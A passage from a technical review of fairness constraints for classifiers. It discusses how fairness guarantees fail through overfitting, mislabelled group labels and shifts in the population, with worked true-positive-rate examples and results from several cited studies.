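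Hashemizadeh and colleagues set no limit in the other direction, because that would have made the range of acceptable models too small compared with the noise in the measurements. To reduce that noise, they based each group's estimate on recent examples as well as the current batch. Of the methods they tested, only theirs reliably met its goal on the training data, but none, including theirs, reduced the disparities on new data. The same could happen when constraining 80 groups, although their results concern accuracy lost through pruning, not TPRs.

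Subramanian and colleagues do not report which tolerance each selected model was trained with, so readers can't tell from their tables whether the original limits held for tweets outside the training data.

### Overfitting in other methods

*Debiasing classifiers* (Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2020) tests three methods that do not use constrained training. One reweights examples before training, and the other two change a finished model's decisions. The paper tests each method with random forests on nine datasets, splitting every dataset into training and test data 100 times.

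On four of the nine datasets, no method reached full fairness on test data. In nearly all the experiments, the results varied widely between splits, and some models became less fair than the originals. The uncertainty in fairness was usually about ten times that in accuracy, so a single split is weak evidence of whether a method works. Some of the failures, however, occurred because one method corrects for equalized odds, while several of the experiments measured other criteria.

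Agrawal and colleagues also analysed a fixed penalty and proved that it adds a term to the variance of the measured objective. The term grows as fairness is given more weight and as a group gets rarer. They therefore tried partial corrections, such as moving example weights only part of the way from 1 to their full values. In 12 of the 27 combinations of dataset and method, a partial correction gave a fairer classifier on new data than the full correction did.

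### Missing and mistaken group labels

All of this assumes that the group labels are right. Subramanian and colleagues kept only fully labelled tweets, so their constraints and tests don't cover people whose tweets were missing labels. If those people write differently, the classifier's error rates for them may differ too.

In the biographies, the program that inferred economic status got about 7% of the labels wrong. If the error rate were the same for the nurses, there would be nearly three times as many wrong labels among them as nurses from outside wealthy countries.

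Errors in group labels can hide a violation. Suppose 7% of the positives in each group of the A and B example carry the other group's label. The positives labelled B then include about 37 people from B and 28 from A, and their TPR is 0.74. The measured deviation for B is 0.096, but the true deviation is 0.18, so the classifier wrongly passes a limit of 0.1. At this error rate, a limit of 0.1 on the measured deviation allows a true deviation of about 0.19.

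If a classifier had exactly equal rates under randomly mislabelled groups, it would also have equal rates under the correct labels, because two mixtures of the groups in different proportions can have equal rates only if the groups themselves do. Projection methods such as LEACE can also tolerate random mislabelling, which shrinks the difference between the groups' average representations without changing its direction. Given enough data, LEACE would still remove the right direction. Group thresholds are more vulnerable, because a mislabelled person also gets the wrong cut-off when the system makes its decision.

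Real labelling errors are rarely this random. The program that labelled the biographies could mislabel a nurse from a poor country who trained in a rich one, and such nurses may differ from others in their group. No method in this comparison corrects for that without better labels. When labels are accurate but scarce, post-hoc correction can help, as it did with *FRAPPÉ*.

### Populations that change

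The guarantees for separate data and calibrated constraints also assume that future cases come from the same population as the training data. If only the groups' shares of actual positives change, each group's TPR stays the same, but the overall TPR can change, and the constraint compares each group with that overall rate. Suppose groups A and B have equal numbers of positives and their TPRs differ by 0.10, so each deviates from the overall TPR by 0.05, the limit. If B's share of all positives later falls to one in eleven, B's deviation rises to 0.09, although the classifier and both groups' TPRs are unchanged. Limiting the TPR difference between pairs of groups avoids this problem.

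If the people within a group change, its TPR can change too, and an audit of the old data won't detect the change. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) proposes finding the largest fairness gap among all populations within a chosen distance of the sample. The distance measures roughly how far people's recorded features would have to move to turn one population into the other. Across 10,000 classifiers, this worst-case gap was usually larger than the true one, as a cautious estimate should be. Such an audit covers only changes within the chosen distance, and a large distance could make almost any classifier fail.

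*From Fragile to Certified* also trained classifiers on different samples of 1,000 people from the same dataset. The classifiers' measured fairness varied widely, especially on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans. An apparent change in the population may therefore be only sampling noise.

Fixed penalties do not protect against a changing population, since they too reflect the data available during training. Projection equalizes the groups' average representations only for the population that supplied the data, and the averages can diverge again as the population changes. Thresholds do not adapt by themselves either, but a developer can reset them in seconds without retraining the model. Resetting them requires recent cases with known groups and true answers, which may take years to collect for loans. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.
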